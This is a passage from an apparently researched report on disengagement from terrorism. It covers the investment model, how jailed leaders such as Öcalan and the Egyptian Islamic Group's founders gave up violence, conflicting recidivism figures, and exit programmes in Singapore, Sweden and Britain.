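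Bakar, another former jihadist, had a breakdown while he was still in his group, and the elders told him that demons had possessed him. His father and sister took him in without holding his past against him, and a couple of friends stood by him when others were frightened off. But he still had to relearn ordinary social life, and even when he sat down for a coffee he worried that he was doing it wrong. It took him about three years to be able to work, study and make friends again. Of Barrelle's 22 interviewees, 18 or 19 mentioned social support (she gives two slightly different percentages).

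In this model, much remains to be done after someone stops attending meetings. But Barrelle did not follow her interviewees over time, so she could not test whether Kalim was more likely to go back than Bakar. The positive level is also demanding. She acknowledges that many ordinary Australians are not keen on pluralism, and that expecting more of former extremists would be unreasonable.

### Whether new ties cause people to leave

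Someone who has decided to leave has good reason to look for new friends, so new friendships may result from the decision rather than cause it. Several findings fit this objection. Barrelle's interviewees began to find jobs, relationships and other interests attractive after they became disillusioned. In the American case studies, the birth of a child helped people leave only if they had begun to doubt, and otherwise strengthened their commitment. Oli, a Tamil in Barrelle's study, began to get on well with Sinhalese people after he concluded that the Sri Lankan government, not the Sinhalese, was to blame for the war.

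A friendship that begins after someone has started to doubt can still determine whether they leave. Freya's comrades who believed in nothing but had nowhere to go might have left if somebody had offered them a place. The objection therefore weakens the claim that new ties start the process of leaving more than the claim that they help people complete it.

The cases from Bima provide some evidence that a relationship can prompt someone to leave. Sofyan's tie to AQ was already years old when AQ changed his mind, so Sofyan cannot have formed it because he wanted to leave. But the evidence comes from only two people, Sofyan and AQ's wife, and both explained their decisions afterwards.

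To find out whether doubts or friendships come first, researchers would need to record when each began, for members who stayed as well as those who left. Chernov Hwang's repeat visits come closest to this. CREST found little information on timing in the studies it reviewed. The comparison of leavers and stayers in Britain and Indonesia also leaves the matter open, because Peace Science Digest's summary does not show whether the stayers had fewer close friends outside. If they had as many as the leavers did, an alternative network could hardly be the deciding factor in leaving.

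Researchers could also look for friendships that grew out of contact members did not choose. Sarah did not pick the women she was imprisoned with, so a wish to leave cannot explain how she met them, although it might explain why she accepted their friendship. A study could take extremist prisoners who happened to share a cell or workshop with members of a group they hated, and compare them with similar prisoners who did not. If the prisoners who had this contact left their movements more often, the contact would be the most likely cause.

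## Why leaders leave less often than followers

AQ, who talked fellow prisoners out of the pro-Islamic State group in Bima, had been one of its leaders. Research on terrorists' roles suggests that leaders are less likely to leave than their followers. Leaders get tired and have doubts too, but they usually lose more by leaving and have fewer places to go. A model that psychologists first tested on couples and friends describes this quite well.

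### The investment model

Caryl Rusbult, a social psychologist, developed the investment model in the early 1980s to explain why people stay in relationships, including unhappy ones. Altier and colleagues propose applying it to terrorism. Its main formula is:

Commitment = satisfaction + investments − alternatives

Commitment is how likely a member is to stay and how bound to the group he feels. Satisfaction has a formula of its own:

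Satisfaction = (actual rewards − actual costs) − (expected rewards − expected costs)

Rewards include friendship and a sense of achievement, and costs include danger and quarrels. The formula subtracts what the member expected, so one member can be more satisfied than another who has the same rewards and costs.

Alternatives are whatever the member could have outside, such as a job or a supportive family. Investments are the time, energy and money he has put in, plus the friends, possessions and memories tied to membership. Altier and colleagues also count threats against people who leave as investments. A threat isn't really something a member has invested, but it also gives him more to lose by leaving.

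The model fits both someone like Sarah, who was unhappy but had few alternatives, and the finding that amnesties do little to tempt contented members.

Psychologists have tested the model on friendships, abusive relationships, jobs, sports and university courses. Altier and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 52 studies with 11,582 participants, in which the model's measures explained more than two-thirds of the variation in people's commitment. Commitment was strongly associated with whether they stayed or left. Differences in personality, such as self-esteem, mattered little or not at all. If that is also true of militants, a commander may stay because of his position rather than unusual stubbornness. But the participants were mostly ordinary people in ordinary relationships, and the model still needs testing on terrorists.

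### A foot soldier and a commander

The scores below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a member leaves when his commitment falls below zero. The foot soldier joined two years ago and could go back to his old trade. The commander has served for twenty years, lost a brother in the fighting and is wanted for murder.

| | Foot soldier | Commander |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rewards minus costs | 6 − 4 = 2 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
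| Expected rewards minus costs | 1 | 1 |
| Satisfaction | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Investments | 4 | 9 |
| Alternatives | 3 | 1 |
| Commitment | 1 + 4 − 3 = 2 | 1 + 9 − 1 = 9 |

The two men are equally satisfied. If a cousin offers the foot soldier a good job, his alternatives rise from 3 to 6, his commitment falls to −1 and he leaves. A bitter quarrel that added 3 to his costs would have the same result. Either change would lower the commander's commitment only from 9 to 6, so he would stay.

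The commander is much harder to shift. A military defeat that cut his rewards from 8 to 2 would lower his commitment to 3, so he would fight on. A settlement offering him amnesty and a place in legal politics might raise his alternatives from 1 to 6, but his commitment would still be 4 if the war were going well. Defeat and a settlement together would bring it to −2.

Different numbers would change the result, and with smaller investments defeat alone would be enough. Nobody knows how to measure a dead brother and a job offer on the same scale. Still, the example shows why a pressure that drives out followers may leave the leaders in place. It omits the possibility that a leader can take his followers and his reputation into peaceful politics, and so keep some of what he has invested.

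### Becoming an "ex"

The investment model gives the chance that someone will leave at a particular moment, but explains little about how they do it. Ebaugh's account of role exit describes some of that process, and Ashley's departure followed it quite closely. Each stage, from the first doubts to life as an "ex", looks harder for terrorist leaders, though Ebaugh was not writing about them.

A commander who shows doubts may lose his command, while a foot soldier who does so may get some sympathy. People considering another role weigh whether their skills would transfer and what they would lose in "side bets", such as status, friends and pension rights built up over the years. Leaders also have less chance to try out another life before leaving. For example, a man whose face is on wanted posters can't take an evening class, as a lookout could.

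After the turning point, people often feel rootless, or "in mid-air," as Ebaugh put it. They then have to deal with others who still see them in the old role. This is harder for a famous leader, who will be known as the former head of a terrorist group for the rest of his life, than for an obscure member, who can keep quiet about his past.

Altier and colleagues suggest that the process can also be circular, with doubts leading to arguments with comrades, which lead to more doubts. Ebaugh warned that people looking back can make an emotional decision sound reasoned.

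Harris (2012), in *A Model of Psychological Disengagement*, gives more detail from the first 25 of the 27 interviews with former bikers, cult members, special forces soldiers and others. Members who were troubled by something looked for reassurance, but the answers they got often made things worse. One man, who had to go on living with his wife and her new boyfriend, asked the leaders of his religious group for help, and they offered him Bible study.

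Members coped with the growing conflict between the group and their view of themselves by deciding that they had never been typical members, by turning to goals they could reach elsewhere, such as having a family, and by collecting justifications for leaving. Many stayed in this state for some time. A special forces soldier could take a year's unpaid leave to prepare, but someone leaving a religious group might pack a small bag one morning, as one interviewee did, with no idea where they would sleep that night.

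Leaders' failures were a common trigger in these accounts, but a leader has nobody above him to fail him. He may also find it harder to get honest answers when he seeks reassurance, because the people he asks depend on him. Harris did not compare leaders with followers, so this is only a plausible extension of the findings.

Harris also found that disappointment with the group was necessary for a real psychological break. People who left only because of outside forces, such as police pressure or family commitments, still identified with the group and wished they could go back. Harris interviewed no members who had stayed, so it's unclear how general this is. But the finding suggests that capturing a leader would stop him without changing his loyalties, unless something also changed his view of the organisation.

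### What the study of roles found

Altier, Boyle and Horgan tested some of these ideas in *Terrorist Transformations* (2022), using autobiographies and interviews with former terrorists. They found that role conflict and role strain made people more likely to leave. Role conflict usually means that one role's demands clash with another's, and role strain means that someone struggles to meet the demands of a single role.

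Harris's interviews contain good examples of both conflict and strain. A member of a motorcycle club took up martial arts and gave up drugs, and his two lives came into conflict: the more seriously he trained, the more he disliked being sent to beat people up for the club. A special forces soldier who had thought he was the fittest he had ever been fell ill and could no longer do basic tasks, which is closer to strain.

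People in leadership and violent roles were less likely to leave. *Terrorist Transformations* attributes this to greater sunk costs and fewer alternatives, as the investment model would predict. *Returning to the Fight* reports that people in logistical and support roles found it easier to leave. Someone who rented flats and moved money for a group has more skills that an employer might want than a gunman does, and fewer enemies, since they may never have committed a crime that a victim's family remembers.

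The finding is credible, but sunk costs are only one possible explanation. Groups tend to promote people who have shown they won't leave, so leaders may have been more committed than their comrades even before their promotion. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the same people before and after they took charge.

The team's data also cover very different organisations. *Returning to the Fight* describes data on 85 people from more than 70 groups. If the comparison of roles uses mostly the same people, few of the leaders can have been in the same group as any of the followers. Some of the apparent effect of leading could then come from the kinds of groups the leaders belonged to.

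Leaders who do stop are not obviously more likely than followers to relapse. *Recidivism After Terrorism Convictions in Belgium* (Vande Velde and Mine, 2026) reports that leadership appeared to protect against reconviction in earlier Belgian data.

### Changing the group instead of leaving it

Unlike a foot soldier, a leader who loses faith in violence can call it off. Collective disengagement usually happens this way. The leader may then stay at the head of the same organisation, with the same friends and much of the same standing, so a count of individual departures might not include him. Some of the gap in departure rates between leaders and followers could therefore reflect leaders changing their groups from the inside.

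Dalgaard-Nielsen points out that some studies look at how whole groups give up violence and others at how individuals leave. A leader who ends a violent campaign belongs in both, so research tends to miss such leaders. Two of the best-known examples, one Egyptian and one Kurdish, made that decision in prison.

### The jailed leaders of al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya

Al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya, or the Islamic Group, grew out of Egypt's student Islamist movement in the 1970s and took part in the plot to kill President Anwar Sadat in 1981. The state jailed its founding leaders that year. In the 1990s its members attacked police officers, officials, Christians and tourists, in a conflict that killed more than a thousand people.

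In July 1997, a defendant at a military trial read out a statement from the jailed leaders calling off all attacks, in Egypt and abroad. The statement surprised the government and many of the group's own members. That November, gunmen from the group killed 62 people, most of them foreign tourists, at a temple in Luxor. The massacre disgusted Egyptians and damaged an economy that depended on tourism. The leaders abroad, some of whom had resisted the ceasefire, accepted it in March 1999.

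The doctrine changed later. In January 2002 the jailed leaders published four short books, the first of a series on "correcting concepts". They argued that jihad is a means to an end and that fighting is forbidden when it does more harm than good. They rejected killing civilians and declaring other Muslims unbelievers, and they later condemned al-Qaeda. Karam Zuhdi, the most senior of them, even called Sadat a martyr. The leaders kept their goal of a state governed by Islamic law.

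By 1997 the security forces had largely beaten the group in its southern strongholds and held thousands of its members, many without trial and in terrible conditions. Ordinary Egyptians had turned against the group. A leader could see that his followers were suffering for a campaign that was not going to succeed.

### Abdullah Öcalan and the PKK

Öcalan helped found the PKK in 1978 as a Marxist movement for an independent Kurdish state. Its war with Turkey began in 1984 and killed about 40,000 people. He led the group from Syria until 1998, when Turkey threatened military action and the Syrian government made him leave. Turkish agents seized him in Kenya in February 1999, and a court sentenced him to death that June. Turkey commuted his sentence to life in prison when it abolished the death penalty.

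Öcalan's goals had started to shift before his capture. He declared a ceasefire in 1993 and talked increasingly about a settlement within Turkey's borders. In prison he read widely, including the American anarchist Murray Bookchin, and by 2005 he had replaced the idea of a Kurdish state with "democratic confederalism", a network of self-governing local councils. The PKK adopted this large change of doctrine without disarming.

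The PKK alternated between war and ceasefire. In August 1999 Öcalan told his fighters to withdraw from Turkey, and most of them did, but the PKK went back to war in 2004. He called for another ceasefire in 2013, which collapsed in 2015. In February 2025 he asked the PKK to disband. It announced its dissolution that May, and in July some thirty fighters burned their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq.

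By then Turkish drones had made it very hard for the PKK to operate inside Turkey. A political way out had also appeared in October 2024, when Devlet Bahçeli, a Turkish nationalist leader allied with the government, unexpectedly suggested that Öcalan might become eligible for release if he ended the group.

The two cases changed in almost opposite orders.

| | Al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya's jailed leaders | Öcalan |
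|---|---|---|
| Tactics | Called off all attacks in 1997 | Ordered a withdrawal in 1999, a ceasefire in 2013 and dissolution in 2025 |
| Doctrine on violence | From 2002, argued that their campaign had been religiously wrong | In 2025, said that the PKK had run its course |
| Goal | Kept the aim of an Islamic state | Gave up the aim of a Kurdish state by 2005 |

The Egyptians rejected the justification for their violence, so if they meant what they wrote, they deradicalized under the definitions used so far. Öcalan is harder to classify. In his 2025 statement he argued that the PKK arose because Turkey denied that Kurds existed and left them no democratic outlet, and that those conditions had changed. His view resembles that of the former republican prisoner in Northern Ireland who thinks the killing was right at the time but is no longer useful.

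### What prison supplied

These leaders did not need any of the prison programmes that Morrison and colleagues say help people leave. Time to reflect was clearly not enough either, because the Egyptians had been in prison for almost sixteen years, including the whole of the 1990s insurgency, when they called off the violence. Their followers' defeat better explains the timing.

Debate among equals probably mattered for the jailed Egyptian leaders, who had known one another since they were students and wrote their books together. Once they agreed, no rival inside the prison could accuse any one of them of selling out, and the government let them travel from prison to prison to argue with their followers. Öcalan had no equals to debate, because he was the only inmate on the island of İmralı until 2009. He still changed his goals, so such debate can't be necessary, though he did have visits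 from lawyers and many books.

Losing day-to-day command may have made it easier for imprisoned leaders to consider stopping. In both organisations, some commanders who were still free were slower to give up than those in prison. Leaders abroad held out against the Egyptian ceasefire for well over a year, and the PKK's commanders in the mountains went back to war in 2004 while Öcalan was in prison. The free commanders still had fighters, money and a daily purpose to lose, whereas the prisoners had only their authority left.

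These leaders' decisions counted because they kept their authority. If Öcalan had lost his in prison, the PKK could have ignored his statement. Morrison and colleagues describe a kind of identity change in which a militant becomes peaceful but keeps many of the same values. This suits a leader particularly well because he can remain the leader.

By contrast, Omar Abdel-Rahman, al-Gama'a's spiritual guide, at first supported the ceasefire but withdrew his support in June 2000, in a statement that his lawyer, Lynne Stewart, passed to a journalist. He was serving a life sentence in the United States for a plot to bomb New York landmarks. He had as much time to think as his old comrades and had seen the group suffer the same defeat, but he was cut off from them, and the Egyptian government could not release him.

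These are cases of leaders who changed, so they don't show how often prison has this effect. Many jailed militants have held out until they died.

### Conversions or bargains

Abdel-Rahman's refusal fits the less flattering view that such changes are bargains with the state, in which prisoners say what their jailers want to hear in return for better conditions, freedom or their lives. Öcalan offered to work for peace at a trial that could have ended with his execution. Egypt's government allowed the "correcting concepts" books to be published and then freed thousands of members, including Zuhdi in 2003.

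The order of events in Egypt is some evidence that the leaders did not simply trade a ceasefire for concessions. They announced the ceasefire before they had won any large concession, and the government was suspicious of it for years. The ceasefire may still have been an opening offer. The religious arguments came more than four years later, when they could help both to win prisoners' release and to convince angry followers.

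A better test of whether the leaders had merely struck a bargain is what they did once the government could no longer keep its side. President Hosni Mubarak, whose government had freed the Egyptian prisoners, fell in 2011. Al-Gama'a then founded a legal party and won seats in parliament. In 2013 the elected Islamist president appointed one of its members governor of Luxor, where the group's militants had massacred tourists in 1997, though he resigned within about a week. After the army removed that president, the state jailed several of the group's leaders again. Some members fought in Syria, but the organisation did not resume its armed campaign in Egypt. If its leaders had only been keeping a bargain, they would probably have returned to violence by then, unless they judged that they would lose again.

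The PKK did worse on the same test. It returned to fighting in 2004 and again in 2015, when talks had produced no settlement. This seems to fit what Altier (2021), in *Violent Extremist Disengagement & Reintegration*, found in thirty years of research on disarming fighters after wars. People won't stop fighting if stopping puts them in danger, and if they have no way back into society, disengagement only subdues violence for a while. Altier considers a voice in government essential for lasting peace, because former fighters can then pursue their grievances without weapons.

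That research deals mostly with poor countries emerging from civil war, so it applies only loosely to Turkey. Still, it suggests that calling something a bargain is a weak objection to it. Peace agreements are bargains too, and a leader can bargain hard while believing that the war was a mistake. The bargaining and the belief may even reinforce each other, since a leader who spends years telling his followers that violence is forbidden might come to believe it.

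A bargain explains Öcalan's decision to end the PKK better than it explains his earlier change of goal. He gave up the idea of a Kurdish state while he was in isolation, was not released for it, and held to the new doctrine for twenty years. Before he decided to end the PKK, Bahçeli had publicly said what Öcalan could get in return. But Öcalan was still a prisoner when the PKK announced its dissolution, so if there was a bargain, Turkey had yet to carry out the largest part of its side.

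## How often people return to extremism

The PKK went back to war twice after its leader had called a halt, and individuals who leave extremist groups sometimes go back too. According to The Intercept (2019), the US National Counterterrorism Center wrote in 2017 that most released terrorists "will probably reengage in terrorist activity", basing this on how often other prisoners reoffend. Researchers who have tracked extremists themselves report rates from about 2 per cent to more than 60 per cent.

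### Why the figures differ so much

*Re-Offending by Released Terrorist Prisoners* (Silke and Morrison, 2020) gathers rates from several countries, including Thomas Renard's 2020 review of 557 Belgian jihadists. The table lists some of these with rates from the newer Belgian study by Vande Velde and Mine and from two American studies, *The Terrorism Recidivism Study (TRS)* (Hodwitz, 2021) and *Risk and Rehabilitation* (Jensen, Doody and Akers, 2024). The last row comes from the study of terrorist memoirs, as reported in *The London Bridge knife attacker was a bad risk for release* (Altier and Boyle, 2019).

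| People followed | What counted as a return | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 557 jihadist convicts, Belgium | New terrorism conviction | 2.3% | Silke and Morrison |
| 407 terrorism convicts, Belgium | New terrorism conviction | 2.5% | Vande Velde and Mine |
| 196 released terrorist prisoners, England and Wales | New terrorism conviction | 3% | Silke and Morrison |
| 354 released terrorism convicts, US | Any new offence or parole violation | 3.1% | Hodwitz |
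| 189 people under a Dutch probation team | Any new offence | 5.8% | Silke and Morrison |
| 714 released Guantánamo detainees | Confirmed return to violent extremism | 16.9% | Silke and Morrison |
| More than 1,800 extremist offenders, US | Any new crime | 18.1% | Jensen and colleagues |
| The same 407 Belgian convicts | Any new conviction | 18.7% | Vande Velde and Mine |
| 1,517 security prisoners, Israel | Return to prison within five years | 60.2% | Silke and Morrison |
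| Memoir writers, 82 exits through prison | Any return to terrorism | 64% | Altier and Boyle |

Reconviction for terrorism is the narrowest measure of return to extremism. It excludes Usman Khan, the London Bridge attacker, who had already served eight years for planning terrorist attacks, because police shot him dead before he could be convicted again. Counting him would raise the rate for England and Wales from 3 to 3.6 per cent. Renard's rate rises from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent when it includes people who had returned to extremism, or were suspected of it, without a new conviction.

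The Guantánamo figure depends on intelligence assessments. American officials suspected another 12.2 per cent of the detainees of returning to extremism, sometimes on a standard that a single unverified source could meet. An independent review in 2014 applied stricter criteria and put the total at 8.4 per cent at most, including suspected cases.

The Israeli prisoners were very different from the others. They had served 32 weeks on average, some had served less than a week, and some had no conviction. Silke and Morrison think many may have been rioters or street protesters and advise against relying on the figure.

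Rates also rise the longer researchers follow people. An earlier analysis of the Belgian records, which ran to 2020, found that 9.9 per cent had been reconvicted of any offence. Four more years of records added 32 reoffenders among the 286 people who appear in both analyses. The rate also rose, to 18.7 per cent, because Vande Velde and Mine left out 208 people convicted in their absence, some of them probably dead or abroad. Only five of these had a new conviction, so including them would have lowered the rate to about 13 per cent.

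A French result seems to contradict Renard's. *The Threat from Europe's Jihadi Prisoners and Prison Leavers* cites a 2020 study of people who left France to fight in Afghanistan, Bosnia or Iraq between 1986 and 2011, 60 per cent of whom committed a new terrorist offence after their return. Long follow-up may partly explain the difference, because the earliest of them had more than thirty years to reoffend. All of them had also been committed enough to travel to a war, while some of the Belgian convicts had only given material help.

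START's *New data shows risk of recidivism is high among extremists*, a summary by a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, covers the same 300 American extremists whose exit barriers Jensen and Simi measured. Nearly half had committed more than one ideological crime before they finally left. This figure doesn't measure how often people return to extremism, because it counts repeat offenders whether or not they had left the movement or gone to prison between crimes.

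### What the Belgian records show

Vande Velde and Mine used Belgium's central criminal record to follow 407 people convicted of terrorism between 2006 and 2024. Ten of them had a new terrorism conviction, and 76 had a new conviction of any kind. About half of the first reoffences were traffic violations serious enough to go to court.

Someone convicted in 2008 had sixteen years to reoffend, while someone convicted in 2023 had about one, but a simple percentage counts them the same way. Survival analysis accounts for this by counting each person only for as long as researchers could observe them.

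Suppose researchers follow ten people and one reoffends in the first year, so 90 per cent are still clear. The records of four others stop then because their convictions are recent, which leaves five. If one of the five reoffends in the second year, 80 per cent stay clear. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the estimated chance of reoffending within two years is 28 per cent. A simple count of two people in ten would give 20 per cent, because it includes the four with short records as if they had stayed clear through the second year.

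This method puts the Belgian convicts' chance of reoffending within five years of conviction at slightly more than 20 per cent, and the estimate barely rises after that. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because an average of 1.6 years passed between a new offence and the conviction for it. None of the 80 people convicted in 2022 or later had a new offence on record, but some may have had new cases that had not yet reached court.

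The researchers also compared groups using hazard ratios. A hazard is the risk, at a given moment, that someone who has not yet reoffended will do so, and the ratio divides one group's hazard by another's. Leaders had roughly a quarter of the risk of people who had only provided material help (a ratio of 0.27). The sample included just 36 leaders, so the estimate is imprecise, and anything from 0.09 to 0.83 is plausible.

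Leaders were probably reconvicted less often because they spent longer in prison. The researchers counted time from conviction, since the records don't show release dates. Of the leaders, 69 per cent had been sentenced to more than five years, compared with 11 per cent of ordinary members. A leader sentenced to eight years in 2018 could still have been in prison when the researchers extracted the data in November 2024. He would have counted as going six years without an offence, although he'd had no chance to commit a driving offence, for example. Reconviction was also much rarer after long sentences in general, at 3.4 per cent for sentences of ten years or more and 28 per cent for those of one to three years.

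Vande Velde and Mine favour this explanation but call it tentative, because they know the sentences imposed but not the time served. Measuring reoffending from the date of release would test it. Until somebody does that, the Belgian figures are no reason to think that leaders who stop are safer than followers who stop. They also provide very little evidence about whether leaders return to terrorism, since the ratio covers all offences, many of which were traffic offences.

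### Two American databases that disagree

Eleven of the 354 people whom Hodwitz followed after release got into trouble again, for offences such as forgery, drugs, minor theft and driving without a licence. None clearly went back to extremism. The closest case was a people smuggler whose customers had once included members of Hizballah, and who returned to smuggling for profit. The overall rate was 3.1 per cent, up from 1.6 per cent two years earlier, partly because some old offences had only just come to light.

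Jensen and colleagues found much more reoffending than Hodwitz did. According to the summary of *Risk and Rehabilitation*, 59.2 per cent of those who reoffended committed new extremist crimes, and another 12.9 per cent committed both extremist and ordinary ones. The overall reoffending rate was 18.1 per cent, so about 13 per cent of all the offenders committed another extremist crime, compared with one doubtful case in 354 in Hodwitz's study.

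The two studies covered different people. Hodwitz included only those convicted of terrorism-related offences after September 11, 2001, many of whom had ties to foreign groups such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Jensen and colleagues went back to 1990 and included people on probation for any extremist crime, along with cases that state and local prosecutors had handled. The rate was 26.4 per cent in the state and local cases and 13.1 per cent in the federal ones.

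This can't explain the whole difference, because even the federal rate is four times Hodwitz's. Different definitions may explain some of the rest, since not every extremist crime is a terrorism offence. So the claim that American extremists almost never return to extremism holds, at most, for people convicted of terrorism.

### What the memoirs add

The terrorist memoirs give the highest rates. Altier and Boyle report that the writers returned after 64 per cent of the periods that ended in prison and after 58 per cent of voluntary exits. The exception, according to *Returning to the Fight*, was when a whole group chose to disarm. That fits Northern Ireland, where the authorities had recalled only ten of 453 released paramilitaries for alleged terrorism by 2011. (Horgan and Braddock's earlier count was 16. A running total can't fall, so the two counts must use different rules.)

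Sageman (2021), in *On Recidivism*, objects that the memoir writers are unrepresentative, and that the share of returners in a sample is not the base rate, meaning the chance that a terrorist in general will return. The objection is strong, because someone who left for good after a few months has less to write a memoir about than someone who left and returned several times. Counting exits rather than people also gives extra weight to those who left repeatedly, but this matters less, because 52 of the 85 writers (61 per cent) returned at least once.

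The memoirs are still useful because, unlike court records, they include returns that the police never discovered, and most of the writers had nobody supervising them after they left. They show that people with long careers in terrorism often leave and return repeatedly, but not how common such careers are.

### Who goes back

*Returning to the Fight* reports that memoir writers were more likely to return if they still held radical beliefs or kept in touch with associates involved in terrorism. The finding about beliefs supports Speckhard and Ellenberg's view that leaving is less likely to last when the person still believes. But the writers described their beliefs after they knew whether they had returned. A man who went back has a reason to remember that he never stopped believing, because otherwise he'd have to explain why he returned to a cause he had given up.

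Marriage, children and jobs mostly did not protect the writers from returning to extremism, at least in the short term. This is surprising, given how well marriage and work predict leaving ordinary crime. But the analysis holds beliefs and connections constant, so it compares married and single people with similar views and contacts. If a wife keeps her husband out of terrorism by getting him away from his old friends, this comparison would miss most of her effect. The result does suggest that marriage gives little protection to a man who keeps seeing those friends.

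People from upper- or middle-class families were less likely to return. Khan had most of the risk factors, according to Altier and Boyle. He was 28, had been a leader in his cell, and had probably kept his beliefs. His family and friends had disowned him after his first conviction, which left him without the outside ties that help people stay away.

Studies disagree about whether age affects the risk of returning. In the memoirs, the chance of going back peaked in the mid to late twenties and fell below 20 per cent by the age of 45. A Dutch study of prisoners found no link. Vande Velde and Mine suggest that the risk depends instead on how long someone had been offending before the terrorist offence. Each extra year between a person's first crime and the terrorist offence lowered the risk of reconviction by about 10 per cent. For the 54 per cent whose first recorded crime was terrorism, age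 seemed to make no difference.

They offer this to reconcile the earlier findings, but it does so only partly, because they were predicting any reconviction, including for bad driving, while the memoir study was predicting a return to terrorism. The same caution applies to their strongest predictor, a previous criminal record. People with five to ten earlier convictions had almost fourteen times the risk of reconviction of those with none, which is what criminologists would expect for ordinary crime. Some other studies found that earlier convictions predict little or nothing about a return to terrorism.

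### Changed, watched or undetected

A low reconviction rate could mean that people have changed, are being watched closely by the authorities, or are reoffending without being caught.

Britain can make released terrorists wear a tag, keep a curfew and stay off the internet, and it can recall them to prison for breaking the rules. The United States does much the same. ISD's *Managing the Release of American ISIS Arrestees* (2023) describes Yousef Ramadan, an Islamic State supporter who went back to prison after he obtained weapons, contacted known felons and refused a search of his devices. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked anyone. Supervision does not always prevent attacks. Khan was wearing a GPS tag during his, and Sudesh Amman stabbed two people in south London in 2020, ten days after his release, while police officers were following him.

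Silke and Morrison doubt that supervision fully explains the low reoffending rate among terrorists, because 13 per cent of serious sex offenders under the same British arrangements reoffend within a year. That comparison may be unfair, since the 3 per cent rate for terrorists counts only new terrorism convictions. The Dutch figures are a better guide because they cover any offence. The reoffending rate was 5.8 per cent for extremists and between 45 and 56 per cent for the probation service's other clients.

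Some of that gap probably existed before anyone went to prison. More than half of the Belgian convicts had no earlier conviction, so they had no habit of crime to go back to. Silke and Morrison also cite a study of murderers in Northern Ireland in the 1970s and 1980s, which found mental illness in 16 per cent of the political killers and 58 per cent of the others. The 16 per cent is probably too high, because doctors assessed political killers only if they behaved strangely in custody. People with no history of crime or mental illness may stay out of trouble after release without having changed much.

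Hodwitz doubts that many returns go undetected, because the authorities caught people for offences as small as using a computer. But one man in the same database had been abusing his partner since before his terrorism offence. He left prison in 2002, and officials learned of the abuse only around 2018, when she reported it. If he could hide violence at home for so long under that kind of scrutiny, others could presumably hide some fundraising or recruiting. A large attack would be much harder to miss, so low recorded rates of return are better evidence that attacks are rare than that quieter support is rare.

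People may also stay away because they have nothing to go back to. Of the 27 Belgians whom Renard identified as known or suspected returners, 24 had at least one offence linked to the war in Syria. Some were over 45, and Renard wondered whether they would have gone back without the war. A researcher who had checked on those men in 2010, before the war began, would have counted them as successes.

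## What exit programmes do and whether they work

Low reconviction rates make exit programmes look successful whether or not they are. About 2.5 per cent of people convicted of terrorism in Belgium were convicted of terrorism again, so a programme that had no effect on them could have reported a success rate of 97.5 per cent. To find out whether a programme works, researchers need to know how many of its participants would have stayed away from extremism without it.

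Anyone judging these programmes also needs to decide what "works" means. Horgan and Braddock found no consensus on what counts as reforming a terrorist, and programmes try to change different things. Some argue with prisoners about doctrine. Others help members who already want to leave, or assign officials and mentors to steer individuals away from violence.

### Religious counselling in Singapore

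In December 2001, Singapore began arresting members of Jemaah Islamiyah who had been planning to bomb Western embassies and other targets. It held them under the Internal Security Act, which lets the government detain people without trial for renewable terms of up to two years. Muslim scholars who had talked to some of the detainees formed the Religious Rehabilitation Group in 2003, and its volunteers have counselled extremist detainees ever since.

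A counsellor first asks the detainee what he believes and which texts he bases it on. Many Jemaah Islamiyah members, for example, had sworn an oath to their leader and thought breaking it would be a sin. The counsellor argues that the oath is not binding and that the passages on jihad do not permit attacks on civilians. He then teaches the detainee how to practise Islam in a country where most people are not Muslims. Psychologists see the detainee separately, and other volunteers help his wife and children with money and schooling. After his release he usually has to continue the counselling, and he needs permission to move house, change jobs or travel abroad.

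The counselling tries to strengthen one push factor, loss of faith in the ideology. Much depends on who makes the argument. According to an article published by the Association for Psychological Science, such programmes use Islamic scholars with "epistemic authority", meaning that detainees accept that they know the subject. A government psychologist could make the same point about a verse and fail to persuade them. The article also describes a counter-terrorism worker in Singapore whose job was to analyse al-Qaeda videos. She often found them convincing and had to go to the clerics at her centre to counter their effect. Unlike her, many detainees presumably do not want to be talked out of their views.

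Few of the terrorists who wrote memoirs gave loss of faith as a major reason for leaving, so the scholars may be addressing one of the weaker pressures to leave. The help for his family may matter more for a man who joined because of friends or relatives, since a wife who can pay the school fees doesn't need the movement's charity.

The scholars are volunteers, but Singapore's programme is mandatory for detainees, according to *The use of psychological interventions in tertiary prevention programs* (Muibu, Vasaturo and colleagues, 2025), a review of programmes around the world. Officials decide when a detainee goes home, so he has an obvious reason to agree with the scholars.

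### Voluntary exit in Sweden

Exit-Sweden works with people who have asked for help. Kent Lindahl, a former neo-Nazi, founded it in 1998, and it operates from a youth centre in Stockholm. Several of its staff are former extremists, so a caller can talk to someone who knows what leaving is like.

The work has five phases. In the motivation phase, a member with doubts makes contact and hears how somebody else got out. In the disengagement phase he has left, often suddenly, and may have no friends, so staff try to be available when he is lonely or frightened. During settlement he finds a flat and an income and stops seeing his old comrades. He does not go over his violence and his beliefs at length until the reflection phase, when many people become anxious, sleep badly or drink too much. By the stabilisation phase he is working or studying, and his main worry may be that somebody will find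 out about his past.

Exit-Sweden mostly tries to lower the barriers to leaving and to supply pull factors such as company and somewhere to live. It leaves ideology until late, which is almost the reverse of the order in Singapore. The people it could help most are those like Freya's comrades in the Australian far right, who no longer believed in anything but had nowhere else to go, though they would have had to know about it and dare to call.

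Muibu and colleagues found 34 programmes with a psychological component and could establish that only three of them, including Exit-Sweden, operated outside prisons and detention centres. A similar German organisation, Exit-Deutschland, takes only people who have already disengaged voluntarily. This is a sensible use of a small organisation's time, but it means Exit-Deutschland can't take credit for their decision to leave.

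### State casework in Britain

Britain runs two casework schemes under Prevent, the part of its counter-terrorism strategy that aims to stop people becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. Channel is for people who seem at risk of being drawn in, and the Desistance and Disengagement Programme is for those who have already been involved.

A Channel case begins with a referral, often from a school. According to The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism*, the police first judge whether the person is at real risk of radicalisation. If so, the case goes to a panel chaired by the local authority, where social services, education and mental-health professionals agree on support, such as a mentor, help at school or treatment for a mental illness. The person has to consent, or a parent does for a child. Since September 2024, police and panels have recorded their assessments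 in a single document that follows the case from referral onwards, according to the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026).

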